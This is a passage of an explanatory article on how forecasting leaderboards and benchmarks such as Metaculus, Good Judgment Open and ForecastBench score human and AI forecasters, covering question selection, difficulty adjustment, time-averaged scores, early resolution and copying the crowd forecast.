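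Claude Opus 4.5 scored +0.30 on toss-ups, −0.69 on near-certain markets and −0.07 overall. Anyone who published only its toss-up forecasts could truthfully report a Brier score 30% lower than the market's. Its score also varied by subject, with +0.29 on sports and −0.61 on financial markets. Four of the ten models beat the price soon after the markets opened, but none did just before they closed.

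When Claude's forecast differed from the market price by more than 20 percentage points, it beat the price in 81% of 68 cases on toss-up markets but only 20% of 81 cases on near-certain ones. A developer could therefore use the model when the market is uncertain and the price otherwise. This rule might serve clients well, but it would also give a flattering record to a developer who counted only the model's own forecasts.

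Lee and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and the 129 toss-up cases include repeated snapshots of some markets. The ratio also makes the losses on near-certain markets look larger. If the market's Brier score there were 0.02, Claude's would be about 0.034, a difference of 0.014. On toss-ups with a market score of 0.25, Claude's advantage would be about 0.075. The exact figures may therefore be unreliable, but the pattern shows how the choice of subset can determine whether a model appears to beat the crowd.

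### Sums and small records

Summing relative scores instead of averaging them removes the incentive in Theorem 3. Ana's total is −0.0625 if she answers all ten questions and only −0.05 if she drops the easy five. Under a sum, forecasters should answer every question where they expect to beat the benchmark. They still have a reason to skip questions where they expect to do worse than the crowd, but skipping those does little harm, since readers have a better forecast available.

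Summing scores has the drawback of rewarding volume. A forecaster who beats the crowd by 0.002 on each of 400 questions totals −0.8. If Ana kept up her average of −0.00625 over 100 questions, she would total −0.625 and rank behind that forecaster, whose advantage per question is about a third of hers. Metaculus ranks tournament entrants by the sum of their peer scores, but it also wanted a leaderboard for people who study fewer questions closely, and an average seemed the obvious choice for that.

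When Metaculus first ranked people by average peer score, the leaders were lucky forecasters who had answered fewer than five questions. Metaculus then required at least 30 questions, and everyone at the top had answered between 30 and 40. Raising or lowering the threshold brought a new group to the top, who had cleared it by 1 to 20 questions. Anyone who missed it by one question was excluded.

One would expect both results from luck. Suppose the peer scores of a forecaster with no particular skill have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 40. The standard deviation of their average score is then 20 over 4 questions and 2 over 400. Among thousands of forecasters, the most extreme averages will mostly belong to those with the shortest records.

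Metaculus chose to bring any record with fewer than 40 questions up to 40 by adding scores of 0. A forecaster who averaged +60 on four questions would therefore get 4 × 60/40 = +6, well behind someone who averaged +15 on 40. Metaculus described this rule when it introduced the leaderboard, but the rule was not in its *Scores FAQ* in August 2026, so it may have changed.

The rule removes the sharp cut-off, but luck still affects scores. In the example above, the standard deviation of the filled average is 2 for someone with 4 questions, 6.3 for someone with 40 and 2 for someone with 400. Luck therefore has the most effect on records of about 40 questions. Metaculus describes needing only about 40 questions to rank well as an advantage.

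Below 40 questions, the filled average works like a sum, because every total is divided by 40. Above 40 it becomes an ordinary average, and Theorem 3 applies again. Metaculus acknowledged that people who cared only about this leaderboard might avoid some questions. It considered letting forecasters decide, irrevocably and before their first prediction, whether a question would count. This would have encouraged them to answer more questions, but also let them choose which ones counted toward their average.

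### How ForecastBench estimates difficulty

Comparisons between AI models have a further complication, because new models appear after many of the old questions have resolved. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, releases 500 questions every two weeks, so a model from 2026 and one from 2024 may have no questions in common. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger (2025), in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that the benchmark originally used ordinary Brier scores, which worked as long as everyone answered the same questions. They replaced these with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score:

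**adjusted score = raw Brier score − estimated question difficulty + mean difficulty.**

Adding the mean difficulty, which is the same for everyone, puts the result back on roughly the scale of an ordinary Brier score. For the half of the questions that come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, the estimated difficulty is the market's own Brier score, so the adjusted score is a relative Brier score with a constant added. In the example, the crowd's expected Brier score is 0.05 on the easy questions and 0.26 on the hard ones, a mean of 0.155. Ana's adjusted score is 0.155 − 0.00625 ≈ 0.149, and Ben's is 0.155.

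The other half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. These have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty with a two-way fixed effects model. The model treats each score as the sum of an overall average, an effect for the forecaster, an effect for the question and noise. ForecastBench estimates the effects that best fit all the scores together.

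The method can compare two models that never answered the same question. Suppose that model A scores 0.10 and model B scores 0.14 on the first question, while B scores 0.20 and model C scores 0.22 on the second. B scored 0.06 worse on the second question, so the fitted difficulty of that question is 0.06 higher. C's score is 0.12 worse than A's, but 0.06 of that gap comes from the harder question, which leaves C 0.06 worse than A.

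In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) uses a similar model in his own experiments and finds that question difficulty explains 62% of the variation in performance. Adding a constant to every forecaster's effect and subtracting it from every question's effect leaves the fit unchanged, so he requires each set of effects to sum to zero. Scores alone can therefore be used to estimate a question's difficulty only relative to other questions.

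The fixed effects model assumes that a hard question adds the same amount to everyone's score. That is reasonable for the uncertainty term q(1 − q), but not for the forecasters' errors, because a model may be good at share prices and bad at conflicts. If B is weak on the subject of the second question, the fit will overestimate that question's difficulty and overrate C. Item response models, which *An IRT forecasting model* extends to probability forecasts, can allow for more differences between questions.

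### Comparing forecasters who share no questions

Bastani and colleagues say their rankings become less certain as forecasters share fewer questions. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of the same questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute listed this problem among the caveats to its parity claim and noted that the extrapolation grows less reliable over time. It planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* also objects that the comparison isn't head-to-head, though it calls the adjustment a serious attempt to solve the problem.

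On market questions, forecasters who answered different sets are compared by how far each beat the market. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's code and data, Dominus (2026) finds that the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on the 57 resolved market questions from their round, compared with 0.1003 for the market. They therefore beat the market by 0.0173. The leading AI system, from Cassi AI, beat it by 0.0220 on its own questions. Ranking Cassi first assumes that beating the market by a given amount was equally hard on both sets.

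Dominus tests this assumption on 423,396 forecasts. As in *TimeSeek*, forecasters do best relative to the market when the price is closest to 50%. The average difference between the most and least certain questions is 0.035, twice the superforecasters' lead, but only 0.013 among the 90 strongest entries. Adjusting for the mix of questions the superforecasters answered changes their lead by just 0.0006. The difficulty adjustment is therefore imperfect, but this doesn't seem to explain the superforecasters' result. Chance is a larger source of doubt, since the 95% intervals for both leads are wide and overlap heavily.

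According to Dominus, the Forecasting Research Institute also tested several scoring methods on simulated data. Rankings from difficulty-adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the true rankings, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. This is a good reason to adjust for difficulty when models answer different questions, although the simulation's realism depends on its assumptions about how models and questions differ.

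Since March 2026, ForecastBench has published its results as a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A perfect forecaster gets 100, and someone who always says 50% gets 50 on the unadjusted scale. In August, the superforecasters' adjusted market score was 0.0596, which is 0.0173 below the mean difficulty of 0.0769 and gives an index of 75.6.

The index always falls when the Brier score rises, but that doesn't make it proper, although the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* argues that it does. For a single question, the index is 100 times the probability that the forecaster gave to the correct outcome. This is the improper rule in Metaculus's example, under which someone who believes 80% should report 100%. Over hundreds of questions the distortion becomes negligible, because the average Brier score is then close to its expected value.

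The index can also change while every forecast stays the same. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their predictions and their lead over the market stayed the same. The mean difficulty had risen by 37% as more questions resolved, and the formula adds that mean to every score. Index values are therefore comparable only if they come from the same day.

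### What to do with unanswered questions

If organisers make everyone answer every question, even raw average scores give a fair comparison on those questions. This rule is easy to impose on software, but it takes human specialists away from the subjects they know best.

ForecastBench comes close to this for AI models. Dominus reports that a model needs forecasts on 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and that the benchmark enters 50% for each missing forecast. An honest forecast from a well-informed model can't have a worse expected score than that, so there is little reason to skip questions. Skipping 5% of the market questions, if they were of average difficulty, would worsen a model's average score by about 0.009, half of the superforecasters' lead over the market.

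A gentler method fills in each skipped question with the crowd forecast. Ben would then get the crowd's 0.26 on each hard question, for an average of 0.155. Ana would get 0.149 by answering everything and 0.150 by answering only the hard five, so she would no longer gain by dropping the easy ones. This ranks forecasters the same way as a sum of relative scores, because a skipped question doesn't change a forecaster's lead over the crowd.

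| Method (lower is better) | Ana, all ten | Ana, hard five only | Ben, easy five only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.149 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| Average relative Brier score | −0.00625 | −0.0100 | 0 |
| Sum of relative Brier scores | −0.0625 | −0.0500 | 0 |
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.149 | 0.145 | 0.155 |
| Average with gaps filled by the crowd | 0.149 | 0.150 | 0.155 |

If a leaderboard fills in skipped questions with the crowd forecast, someone who answers nothing gets the crowd's score, which Metaculus found was better than most of its forecasters' scores. Such a leaderboard needs to show the share of questions each forecaster answered beside the score, or set a minimum share.

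Another method is to compare two forecasters only on the questions they both answered. On the easy five, Ana's expected score is 0.0475 and Ben's is 0.050, so she is slightly ahead. This avoids inventing missing answers or estimating difficulty. But the result covers only the shared questions, which here are the ones Ben chose, and doesn't measure Ana's knowledge of the hard ones.

Murphy used such paired comparisons to test his own forecasting system against others on past ForecastBench questions from two dates. His system had an overall Brier Index of 73.3. Grok 4.20 scored 70.5, which is 2.8 points lower, but it had forecasts only for the first date, when the questions were harder. On those questions alone, the gap was 1.4 points, too small to rule out chance. Foresight-32B had forecasts only for the second date. Its score was 4.0 points below his system's overall score, but the gap on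 the shared questions was 5.6 points.

Grok and Foresight had no date in common, so they can't be compared directly in Murphy's data. Their published scores differ by 1.2 points. Comparing each with Murphy's system suggests a gap of about 4.2 points, but only if his system was equally strong on both dates. The fixed effects model relies on the same kind of indirect comparison, across many more models and questions.

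### Dependence on who else took part

All of these methods except compulsory answering and ForecastBench's 50% rule measure a forecaster against other people or models, so the score depends on who they are. Suppose a few experts join Ana's tournament and move the crowd forecast on the hard questions from 60% to 52%. Her expected relative score on each one shrinks from −0.01 to −0.0004, although her forecast is the same and still exactly right. A peer score of +15 against novices also means something different from +15 against professionals.

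Peer scores can't show whether a whole field is improving, because they add up to zero on every question however good the forecasters are. Using a market as the benchmark only partly solves this. If AI systems traded heavily on the markets that ForecastBench uses, prices might become more accurate, and a model that forecast as well as before would appear to get worse.

A client needs a probability close to the truth, and a forecaster can beat a poor crowd without providing one. If the true probability is 50% and the crowd says 90%, a forecaster who says 75% is off by 25 percentage points but has an expected relative score of −0.0975, almost ten times Ana's lead on her hard questions.

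## Late forecasts and time-averaged scores

Most questions get easier to forecast as the deadline approaches. A difficulty adjustment that gives each question a single number applies the same correction to early and late forecasts, so a forecaster can improve their record by answering the same questions later than everyone else.

### Why waiting pays

Suppose a question asks whether a parliament will pass a bill by the end of June, and a committee will vote on the bill halfway through the period when the question is open. The committee is equally likely to approve or reject it. The bill's chance of passing will be 90% after an approval and 10% after a rejection, so until the vote it is 50%. Ana and Ben both know all this. Ana forecasts 50% on the opening day and moves to 90% or 10% after the vote. Ben waits for the vote and then gives the same forecast as Ana.

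Ana's expected Brier score is 0.25 on each day before the vote and 0.09 on each day after it. If the platform scores only the last forecast, she and Ben both get 0.09, and her early forecast doesn't affect her score. If the platform averages over the days each of them had an active forecast, Ana gets 0.17 and Ben gets 0.09, so Ben looks almost twice as accurate even though they agree about everything.

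This happens because correct probabilities become less uncertain on average as information arrives. A question's uncertainty today, q(1 − q), equals the uncertainty expected at a later date plus the variance of the later probability. Here, 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16. News can make a question harder, as when a border dispute raises the risk of war from 5% to 50%, but expected uncertainty never rises.

Early forecasts are usually more useful than late ones. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* compares two predictions of an industry's sales for the next year, both with an error of 1%. The one made 365 days before publication of the official figures is better than the one made five days before, but a score based only on the error would rate them equally.

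The most prominent score on a Good Judgment Open profile gives late forecasters this advantage. According to the platform's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it calculates a Brier score for every day on which a user had an active forecast, averages the daily scores for each question, and then averages across questions. Days before the first forecast don't count, so users could improve their score by entering every question in its final week. The platform's leaderboards use a different score, described below.

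Good Judgment Open blocks two cruder tactics. Users can't withdraw a forecast, because some would do so once they were clearly going to get a bad score. If an event happens while the question is still open, the platform backdates the closing and counts only forecasts made up to the day before the event, so that people can't read about it in the news and then forecast it.

### Averaging over the whole question

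Early in its history, Metaculus announced in *New scoring system* (2016) that it would reward users for being right for as long as possible, and not for "sneaking in with a prediction at the end". It acknowledged the drawback that a last-minute prediction would now have very little effect.

Metaculus illustrates its current method with a question that is open for five days and resolves Yes. The example uses the baseline score, a rescaled log score that gives 0 for a forecast of 50% and +100 for a correct forecast of 100%. When a question resolves Yes, a forecast of p scores 100 × (1 + log₂ p).

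| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast standing | none | 40% | 70% | 70% | 80% | |
| Baseline score | 0 | −32 | +49 | +49 | +68 | +27 |

The forecaster makes no forecast on day 1 and scores 0. She enters 40% on day 2, which scores −32 because the answer turns out to be Yes. On day 3 she moves to 70%, which scores +49. She doesn't visit the site on day 4, so her 70% stands and scores +49 again. On day 5 she raises it to 80%, which scores +68. The five scores add up to 134, for an average of +27. Metaculus weights forecasts by exact time rather than whole days, so a forecast that stands for an hour counts for 1/24 as much as one that stands for a day.

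Someone who waited until day 5 to forecast, also at 80%, would average 68/5, or about +14. If Metaculus averaged only over days with a forecast, the order would reverse, with the late entrant getting +68 and the first forecaster about +34.

With hindsight, the first forecaster would have done better to skip day 2 as well, but she didn't know the answer then. If she really believed the probability was 40%, her expected score for that day was about +3, which is better than the 0 for staying out. Metaculus therefore advises anyone who expects to do better than 0 to forecast as early as possible.

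People who publish the record of a crowd forecast also have to choose whether to score it over the whole time a question was open or only at the end. *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* uses the average Brier score over the whole time, which is the score a reader could expect from checking the forecast at a random moment. A commenter on the analysis pointed out that Metaculus's own default at the time was the score at resolution. Since questions tend to get easier as they near resolution, that default will usually give the crowd a better score.

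### What a missing day should count for

Giving a zero for each missing day works well only if zero is an ordinary score. A 50% forecast earns zero under the baseline score, and the average forecaster earns zero under the peer score. Metaculus explains that under its older relative score, a forecaster gets 0 for each day before entering, the same as for entering that day's median forecast, so latecomers neither gain nor lose against the crowd on the days they miss.

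With a raw Brier score, however, zero is perfect, so multiplying the score by the participation rate (the share of the question's life for which a forecaster had a forecast standing) has the same effect as giving a perfect score for every missing day. Ben's 0.09 over half the question's life becomes 0.045. A forecaster who has a forecast standing for only 1% of the time can't score worse than 0.01, even after giving 0% to an event that happens.

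Good Judgment Open's leaderboards avoid this problem by taking the difference between a user's average daily Brier score and the crowd's median score on the same days before multiplying by the participation rate. Suppose the crowd says 60% before the committee votes and gives the correct probability afterwards, so that its expected Brier score falls from 0.26 to 0.09. Ana is then ahead of the crowd by 0.01 for half the time the question is open, while Ben is never ahead of it.

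| Method (lower is better) | Ana, from the opening day | Ben, from the committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| Last forecast only | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Average over days with a forecast | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Raw average times participation rate | 0.17 | 0.045 |
| Relative score times participation rate | −0.005 | 0 |
| Early days filled with the crowd's score | 0.17 | 0.175 |

Forecasters who expect to do worse than the crowd early on still have a reason to wait, but their waiting does little harm. A leaderboard that averages time-averaged scores across questions can also discourage forecasters from entering a question late. Metaculus gives the example of a forecaster who has averaged +20 on 40 questions and enters another one halfway through. If she again scores +20 while she is present, her time-averaged score on that question is +10 and her overall average falls to 19.8, which gives her a small reason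 not to enter. Metaculus considered weighting each question by the forecaster's coverage, which would keep her average at +20.

### Filling the gap with the crowd

Organisers can also give late entrants the crowd's actual score for the days they missed. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, describe this rule in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which the American intelligence research agency IARPA ran to test combinations of people and statistical models. In the 2019 round, their 547 participants answered questions that stayed open for two weeks to eight months. The scorers carried each forecast forward until its author changed it. For the days before someone's first forecast, they filled in the median score of the others in the same experimental group.

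In the example, Ben gets the crowd's 0.26 for the first half, which raises his average to 0.175 and puts him slightly behind Ana. The method keeps the result on the Brier scale, but a latecomer's score then depends partly on other people's forecasts. If Ben entered on the final day, nearly all of his score would come from the crowd's forecasts.

A more direct method is to compare each forecast with the crowd's view at the time. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, did this with 55,463 forecasts from an earlier IARPA tournament, held between 2011 and 2015. For each forecast, they took the median of the previous 11, each from a different person, and subtracted the new forecast's Brier score from the median's. A late forecast is then compared with other fairly late forecasts, so it gains little from being made close to the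 deadline.

The method works less well on a question that attracts few forecasts, where the previous 11 may be weeks old and the newcomer may be ahead only because of that day's news. Karvetski and colleagues describe their median as a rolling benchmark of difficulty, not the most accurate crowd forecast they could have built. The measure also gives no credit for later updates, because it uses only each person's first forecast with a written explanation on each question. To rank people over a whole season, they used a second measure that scores forecasts daily and fills gaps with medians, and they note that it does reward updating.

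### Events that end a question early

Averaging scores over time causes a more serious problem when the event can end the question early. Many questions ask whether something will happen before a deadline, such as a minister resigning or two governments signing a deal. They can resolve Yes on any day, but No only at the deadline.

Suppose the platform averages over the days the question was open, and a question scheduled for 100 days resolves after 10. Sempere and Lawsen point out that anyone who forecast on those 10 days then gets credit for 100% participation instead of 10%. They show in Theorem 5 that this makes the score improper.

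In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks. If it doesn't happen by then, it never will, and the question closes as No after a year. A forecaster reports p for the first two weeks and, if the question is still open, 0% for the other 50. If the event happens, the two weeks make up the whole average, and the score is (1 − p)². If it doesn't, the first two weeks make up only 2/52 of the average, and the remaining weeks add nothing because the forecast of 0% is correct. The expected score is therefore

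0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p².

The best report is the p at which the slope of this expression is zero, so 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.9 × (2/52) × p. Solving for p gives 0.1/0.1346, or about 74%. Honestly reporting 10% gives an expected score of 0.081, more than three times as bad as the 0.026 for reporting 74%.

In general, if t is the true probability and f is the early period's share of the full time, then

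**best report = t / (t + (1 − t)f).**

This is the same as dividing the true odds by f. In the example, the true odds are 1 to 9 and the early period is 1/26 of the year, so the best report has odds of 26 to 9. For a 1% risk that could only happen on the first day of a two-year question, the best report is about 88%. Using a relative score doesn't change the best report.

Sempere and Lawsen anticipate the objection that few questions look like this. In reply, they imagine a platform asking, at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, about the chance of a nuclear exchange within two years. Most of the risk would have come in the first weeks, so the platform would have rewarded exaggeration just when accurate forecasts mattered most.

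The flaw could also have affected research on how to combine forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, the team that won the 2011–2015 IARPA tournament, averaged its members' forecasts and then "extremised" them, moving 70% to perhaps 85% and 30% to perhaps 15%. Sempere and Lawsen show that the improper score can reward this even when the original probabilities are correct. If an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's life and can't happen afterwards, an early forecast of 75% has a lower, and therefore better, expected score than an honest 60% (0.150 against 0.168). Under an ordinary Brier score, the honest forecast would do better (0.24 against 0.2625).

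They think the overall effect on this research was small. By Good Judgment's own figures, its superforecasters' median forecasts were 35% to 72% more accurate than those of any other research team, so an undeserved advantage of 10% or 20% would not have changed which team won. The flaw also encourages higher forecasts on questions that can end early only if the answer is Yes, so it can't explain a benefit from lowering a forecast from 30% to 15% on such questions.

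### Keeping the scheduled end date

The repair is to divide by the time the question was scheduled to be open, even if it resolves sooner. In the example, the first two weeks then count for 2/52 of the average whatever happens, and the expected score becomes

(2/52) × [0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × p²].

The expression in brackets is the ordinary expected Brier score, so the best report is again 10%. The repair works because each day's weight no longer depends on the outcome.

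Metaculus follows this rule by setting scores to 0 from the resolution date to the scheduled closing date and including those zeros in the average. Its example is a question on whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. Without the rule, users could report nearly 100% at first, when only a Yes could resolve the question, and lower their forecasts towards the end.

The drawback is that a correct early forecast earns surprisingly little. If an event happens two weeks into a one-year question, someone who forecast 90% from the opening day gets a baseline score of 85 × 2/52, or about +3. Sempere and Lawsen report that new users asked about this often enough for Metaculus to add an entry to its FAQ.

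The repair also doesn't remove the advantage of late entry. Sempere and Lawsen's corrected formula for the raw Brier score still counts the days before a forecaster's first forecast as zero, which is a perfect score. A platform needs to use both the scheduled end date and a fair value for missing days.

When Sempere and Lawsen contacted Good Judgment, the company replied that it already knew about the problem from an unpublished paper by Karvetski, Minto and Twardy. The company had told IARPA about the problem during the tournament, but other participants voted not to correct the rule. It also said that its Superforecasters' in-house platform used a proper scoring rule.

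It is less clear whether the public site still has the flaw. Good Judgment Open's FAQ, last updated in August 2023, defines the participation rate as the percentage of "possible days" on which a user had a forecast standing. It does not specify whether these days run to the scheduled end or stop when the question resolves early. According to the FAQ, questions about whether an event will happen before some date generally close as soon as it happens. If the possible days stop then too, the incentive in Theorem 5 remains.

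### Following the news and finding neglected questions

Even a repaired time-averaged score rewards regular updating as well as judgment. Suppose an event has a constant risk of happening, adding up to 40% over a question's life. The correct forecast starts at 40% and falls for as long as the event doesn't happen, reaching 23% at the halfway point. A forecaster who correctly says 40% on the opening day and never updates adds about 0.032 to her expected time-averaged Brier score. She could have avoided this loss by lowering her forecast once a week, without learning anything new. The loss is almost twice the superforecasters' lead over the market on ForecastBench.

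Forecasters can also gain easily when others neglect to update their forecasts. Suppose everyone left a forecast of 60% on a question weeks ago, and the government then announces that it will take the action being forecast. A newcomer who reads the announcement and enters 99% earns a peer score of about +50 for each remaining day once the question resolves Yes. With 30% of the question's life left, that comes to +15 for the question as a whole. If Metaculus weighted its averages by coverage, as it once considered, the full +50 would count towards the newcomer's average, but with a smaller weight. A forecaster who specialised in finding such questions could build an excellent average.

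Metaculus acknowledges both problems. A user who forgets to update may get a poor score because of a lack of time rather than poor judgment, which makes good judgment harder to identify. But Metaculus has a good reason to reward updates, since it wants to give the public accurate forecasts in real time. A reader who visits the site in October wants a current probability, and a newcomer who corrects an outdated 60% forecast helps that reader.

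So the right score depends on what the client needs. A company that wants someone to watch a dozen risks all year should care about the time average, since forgetting to update would be a failure in that job. A minister who wants advice on a decision this afternoon needs to know how good an adviser's forecasts are when they are first made, and the time average mixes this with how diligently the adviser updates them.

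Organisers can also reduce forgetting directly. Benjamin and colleagues report that participants in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition received $20 a week for making at least five forecasts, three of which had to be updates of earlier ones where possible. This requirement makes comparisons among paid participants fairer, but a volunteer platform can't easily impose it.

### Scoring a single moment

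A spot score counts only the forecast standing at one fixed moment. Everyone has had access to the same news by then, and nobody gains by watching the question afterwards. Metaculus hides the crowd forecast when a question opens and, unless it announces otherwise, takes the spot score when it reveals that forecast. Forecasters with a forecast standing at that moment get 100% coverage, and everyone else gets none.

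When Metaculus redesigned its scores in 2023, it considered a leaderboard based on forecasts at one set moment, by default two or three days after a question opened. It compared this idea to the writer Scott Alexander's annual contest, which scores everyone on their forecasts from one date shortly after the contest opens. Metaculus also considered scoring forecasts 10% of the way through a question's life, which would have given people more time to enter while still testing them well before the outcome was known.

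Spot scores also have timing problems. If the scoring moment is late, forecasters have no reason to enter early, and the public goes without forecasts in the meantime. After it, they have no reason to update. Organisers must also decide in advance how to treat questions that resolve before the scoring moment. Leaving them unscored keeps the rule proper but excludes events that happen quickly from the record. Scoring the last forecast before resolution would bring back the flaw described in Theorem 5 in an extreme form. On a question that can resolve early only as Yes, early forecasts would count only if the event happened, so the best early report would always be 100%.

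### The scoring moment in tournaments for AI systems

Metaculus uses spot scores in its main tournaments for AI systems. In the spring 2026 season, according to Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results*, it ranked 173 bots by the sum of their spot peer scores on 297 questions due to resolve between January and May. The results don't give the exact scoring time, but Metaculus probably followed its usual rule of scoring forecasts at the moment it reveals the crowd forecast. For the summer season, Metaculus told developers that its normal FutureEval tournaments do not require bots to update their forecasts.

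A bot that has no forecast standing at the scoring moment gets 0 for that question. In spring, the bot Preseen-Chestnut averaged 18.3 points a question and Mantic's bot averaged 16.0, but Mantic's finished a place higher because it had scores on about 293 questions, compared with about 228 for Preseen-Chestnut. The results don't show whether the missing questions came from a late start, technical failures or a choice to skip them.

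Metaculus also runs a tournament called Market Pulse, in which bots have to keep updating their forecasts while a question is open. Time-averaging suits bots because they can check every open question each morning, which people with jobs can't do, although each check costs money. A bot's success in a time-averaged contest may therefore owe more to persistence than the same result under spot scoring would.

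Part of the bot's winning lead in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup could have come from frequent updates, since the Cup probably used time-averaged scores. The FutureEval comparisons with Pro Forecasters largely exclude that advantage because they used spot scores. In spring, nine of the ten Pros ranked above every individual bot on the 99 questions they had in common, but the difference between the teams' combined forecasts was not statistically significant. By summer, the bots had caught up with the Pros, which more frequent updating can't explain.

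## Copying the crowd forecast

Forecasters can also build a good record by repeating the crowd forecast on every question, without doing any research. On a platform that displays a running median or a market price, copying takes a few seconds per question, and a simple program can automate it.

### Why the average forecast beats the average forecaster

In Theorem 4, Sempere and Lawsen consider a relative score that compares a forecaster's Brier score with the average of everyone else's. They prove that forecasters should enter the average forecast instead of leaving a question blank, even if they know nothing about it. The proof uses the convexity of squared error, meaning that the penalty rises faster the further a forecast is from the outcome.

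Suppose several forecasters report probabilities with a mean of m, and the outcome is x, which is 1 or 0. Split each forecaster's error, p − x, into (p − m) + (m − x), then square it and average over the forecasters. The cross term 2(p − m)(m − x) averages to zero, because deviations from a mean cancel out. This leaves

**average Brier score = (m − x)² + variance of the forecasts.**

A forecaster who copies the crowd's mean forecast m gets a Brier score of (m − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This beats the crowd's average score by exactly the variance of the forecasts. The advantage holds whichever way the question resolves, and disappears only if everyone gave the same forecast. The log score is also convex, so copying the mean earns a peer score of zero or better.

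Suppose three people forecast 30%, 60% and 90%, and a fourth copies the crowd forecast of 60%, which is both the mean and the median. The table shows each person's peer score and relative score, an older Metaculus score that compared each forecast with the median of the others. Both scores are multiplied by 100, and higher is better.

| Forecast | Peer score if Yes | Peer score if No | Score against the median if Yes | Score against the median if No |
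|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −82.8 | +102.2 | −69.3 | +56.0 |
| 60% | +9.6 | +27.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | +63.7 | −157.3 | +40.5 | −138.6 |
| 60%, copied | +9.6 | +27.6 | 0 | 0 |

The copier earns a positive peer score whether the question resolves Yes or No, but scores exactly zero against the median. Because peer scores add up to zero, the copier's points come from the other forecasters. The forecaster who reached 60% through research gets +9.6 after a Yes, but would have earned +14.4 without the copier.

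Theorem 4 applies to the mean, but Metaculus displays a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Copying a median can lose points on a single question. If three people forecast 5%, 5% and 80%, a fourth who copies the median of 5% gets a peer score of −92 if the question resolves Yes. But Metaculus reports that its crowd forecast has a positive peer score overall, because it is less noisy and less biased than most individual forecasters and updates more often.

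### How Metaculus brought back a reward for copying

A forecaster who copies the crowd and scores zero against it can still win money when most people score below zero. Under the tournament rules that Metaculus (2022) described, a forecaster's share of the prize money was proportional to coverage multiplied by the exponential of the total score. That product was 1 for a copier with full coverage and a score of 0, and at most 0.41 for a forecaster with a total of −0.89 (on the unmultiplied scale).

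Metaculus calculated that a bot copying the median forecast would have finished first in its Trade Signal Tournament and won about 15% of the prize money. It warned that if the owner shared the bot with friends, ten copies would almost certainly take most of the pool. If everyone else's results had stayed the same, ten copies would have taken about 64%.

Copiers therefore earned no points under the older score, but they could still win money under the prize formula. When Metaculus moved its tournaments to peer scores in March 2024, copying began to earn points, because the benchmark was now the average forecaster instead of the crowd forecast.

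In return, Metaculus got a score that was less discouraging and no longer depended on the quality of the crowd forecast. In *New Tournament Scoring*, Metaculus's explanation of the change, Sylvain adds that easy questions no longer affect the prizes. For example, if everyone gives a 99.9% chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, everyone's peer score is 0.

The new rule also makes prizes proportional to the square of the total peer score, which limits how much money copying can earn. Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* gives an example with 30 questions and a $1,000 prize pool, in which a forecaster who averages +40 wins $762 and one who averages +10 wins $48. If a copier averaged +10, they would win only a sixteenth of what the best forecaster wins.

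### What copied forecasts do to the crowd

Metaculus's original points system gave an even stronger reason to copy, because on some questions forecasters gained points however wrong they were. Sempere and Lawsen report that one of them, a top-50 forecaster on the site, thought a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months by entering the crowd median without thinking. They also found that at least one of the top ten forecasters was less accurate per question than the crowd forecast.

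Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that Anthony Aguirre, a founder of Metaculus, defended this system. He argued that the site becomes more useful as people make more predictions, so it should reward them for taking part. People who want points without effort do best by repeating the existing forecast, which leaves it unchanged.

That defence works only while nothing changes. Suppose ten people have researched a question and say 30%, and thirty others have copied them. News then raises the probability to 80%, and all ten researchers update. Without the copiers, the crowd forecast would now be 80%. With them, the mean rises only to 42.5%, and the median stays at 30%, because thirty of the forty forecasts are still 30%.

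Sempere and Lawsen call this effect stickiness and point out that people lazy enough to copy are also unlikely to update often. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helps if the copiers have left the site, but it helps less if they are bots that copy the crowd forecast every hour. In the example, each round of copying would close a quarter of the mean's remaining gap, but the median would stay at 30% because the bots' own forecasts would hold it there and they would keep copying it.

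Copying also makes a crowd look more certain than it is. Suppose ten independent forecasts have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Treating them as a random sample gives a standard error of 4.7 points for their mean. If ninety more people then copy the mean, the same calculation gives 0.47 points, even though they have added no information. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point with the example of a thousand people all saying exactly 35.8%.

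Sempere and Lawsen see little harm in new users entering something close to the crowd median and adjusting it slightly using their own judgment. The adjustments may improve the crowd forecast, and the users get a lot of practice.

### Herding among professional forecasters

Economists have studied why professionals might stay close to the consensus even when no platform gives them points for it. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models two managers who decide in turn whether to invest. Each manager is either smart or dumb but doesn't know which. Smart managers tend to receive the same informative signal about the investment, while dumb ones receive unrelated noise.

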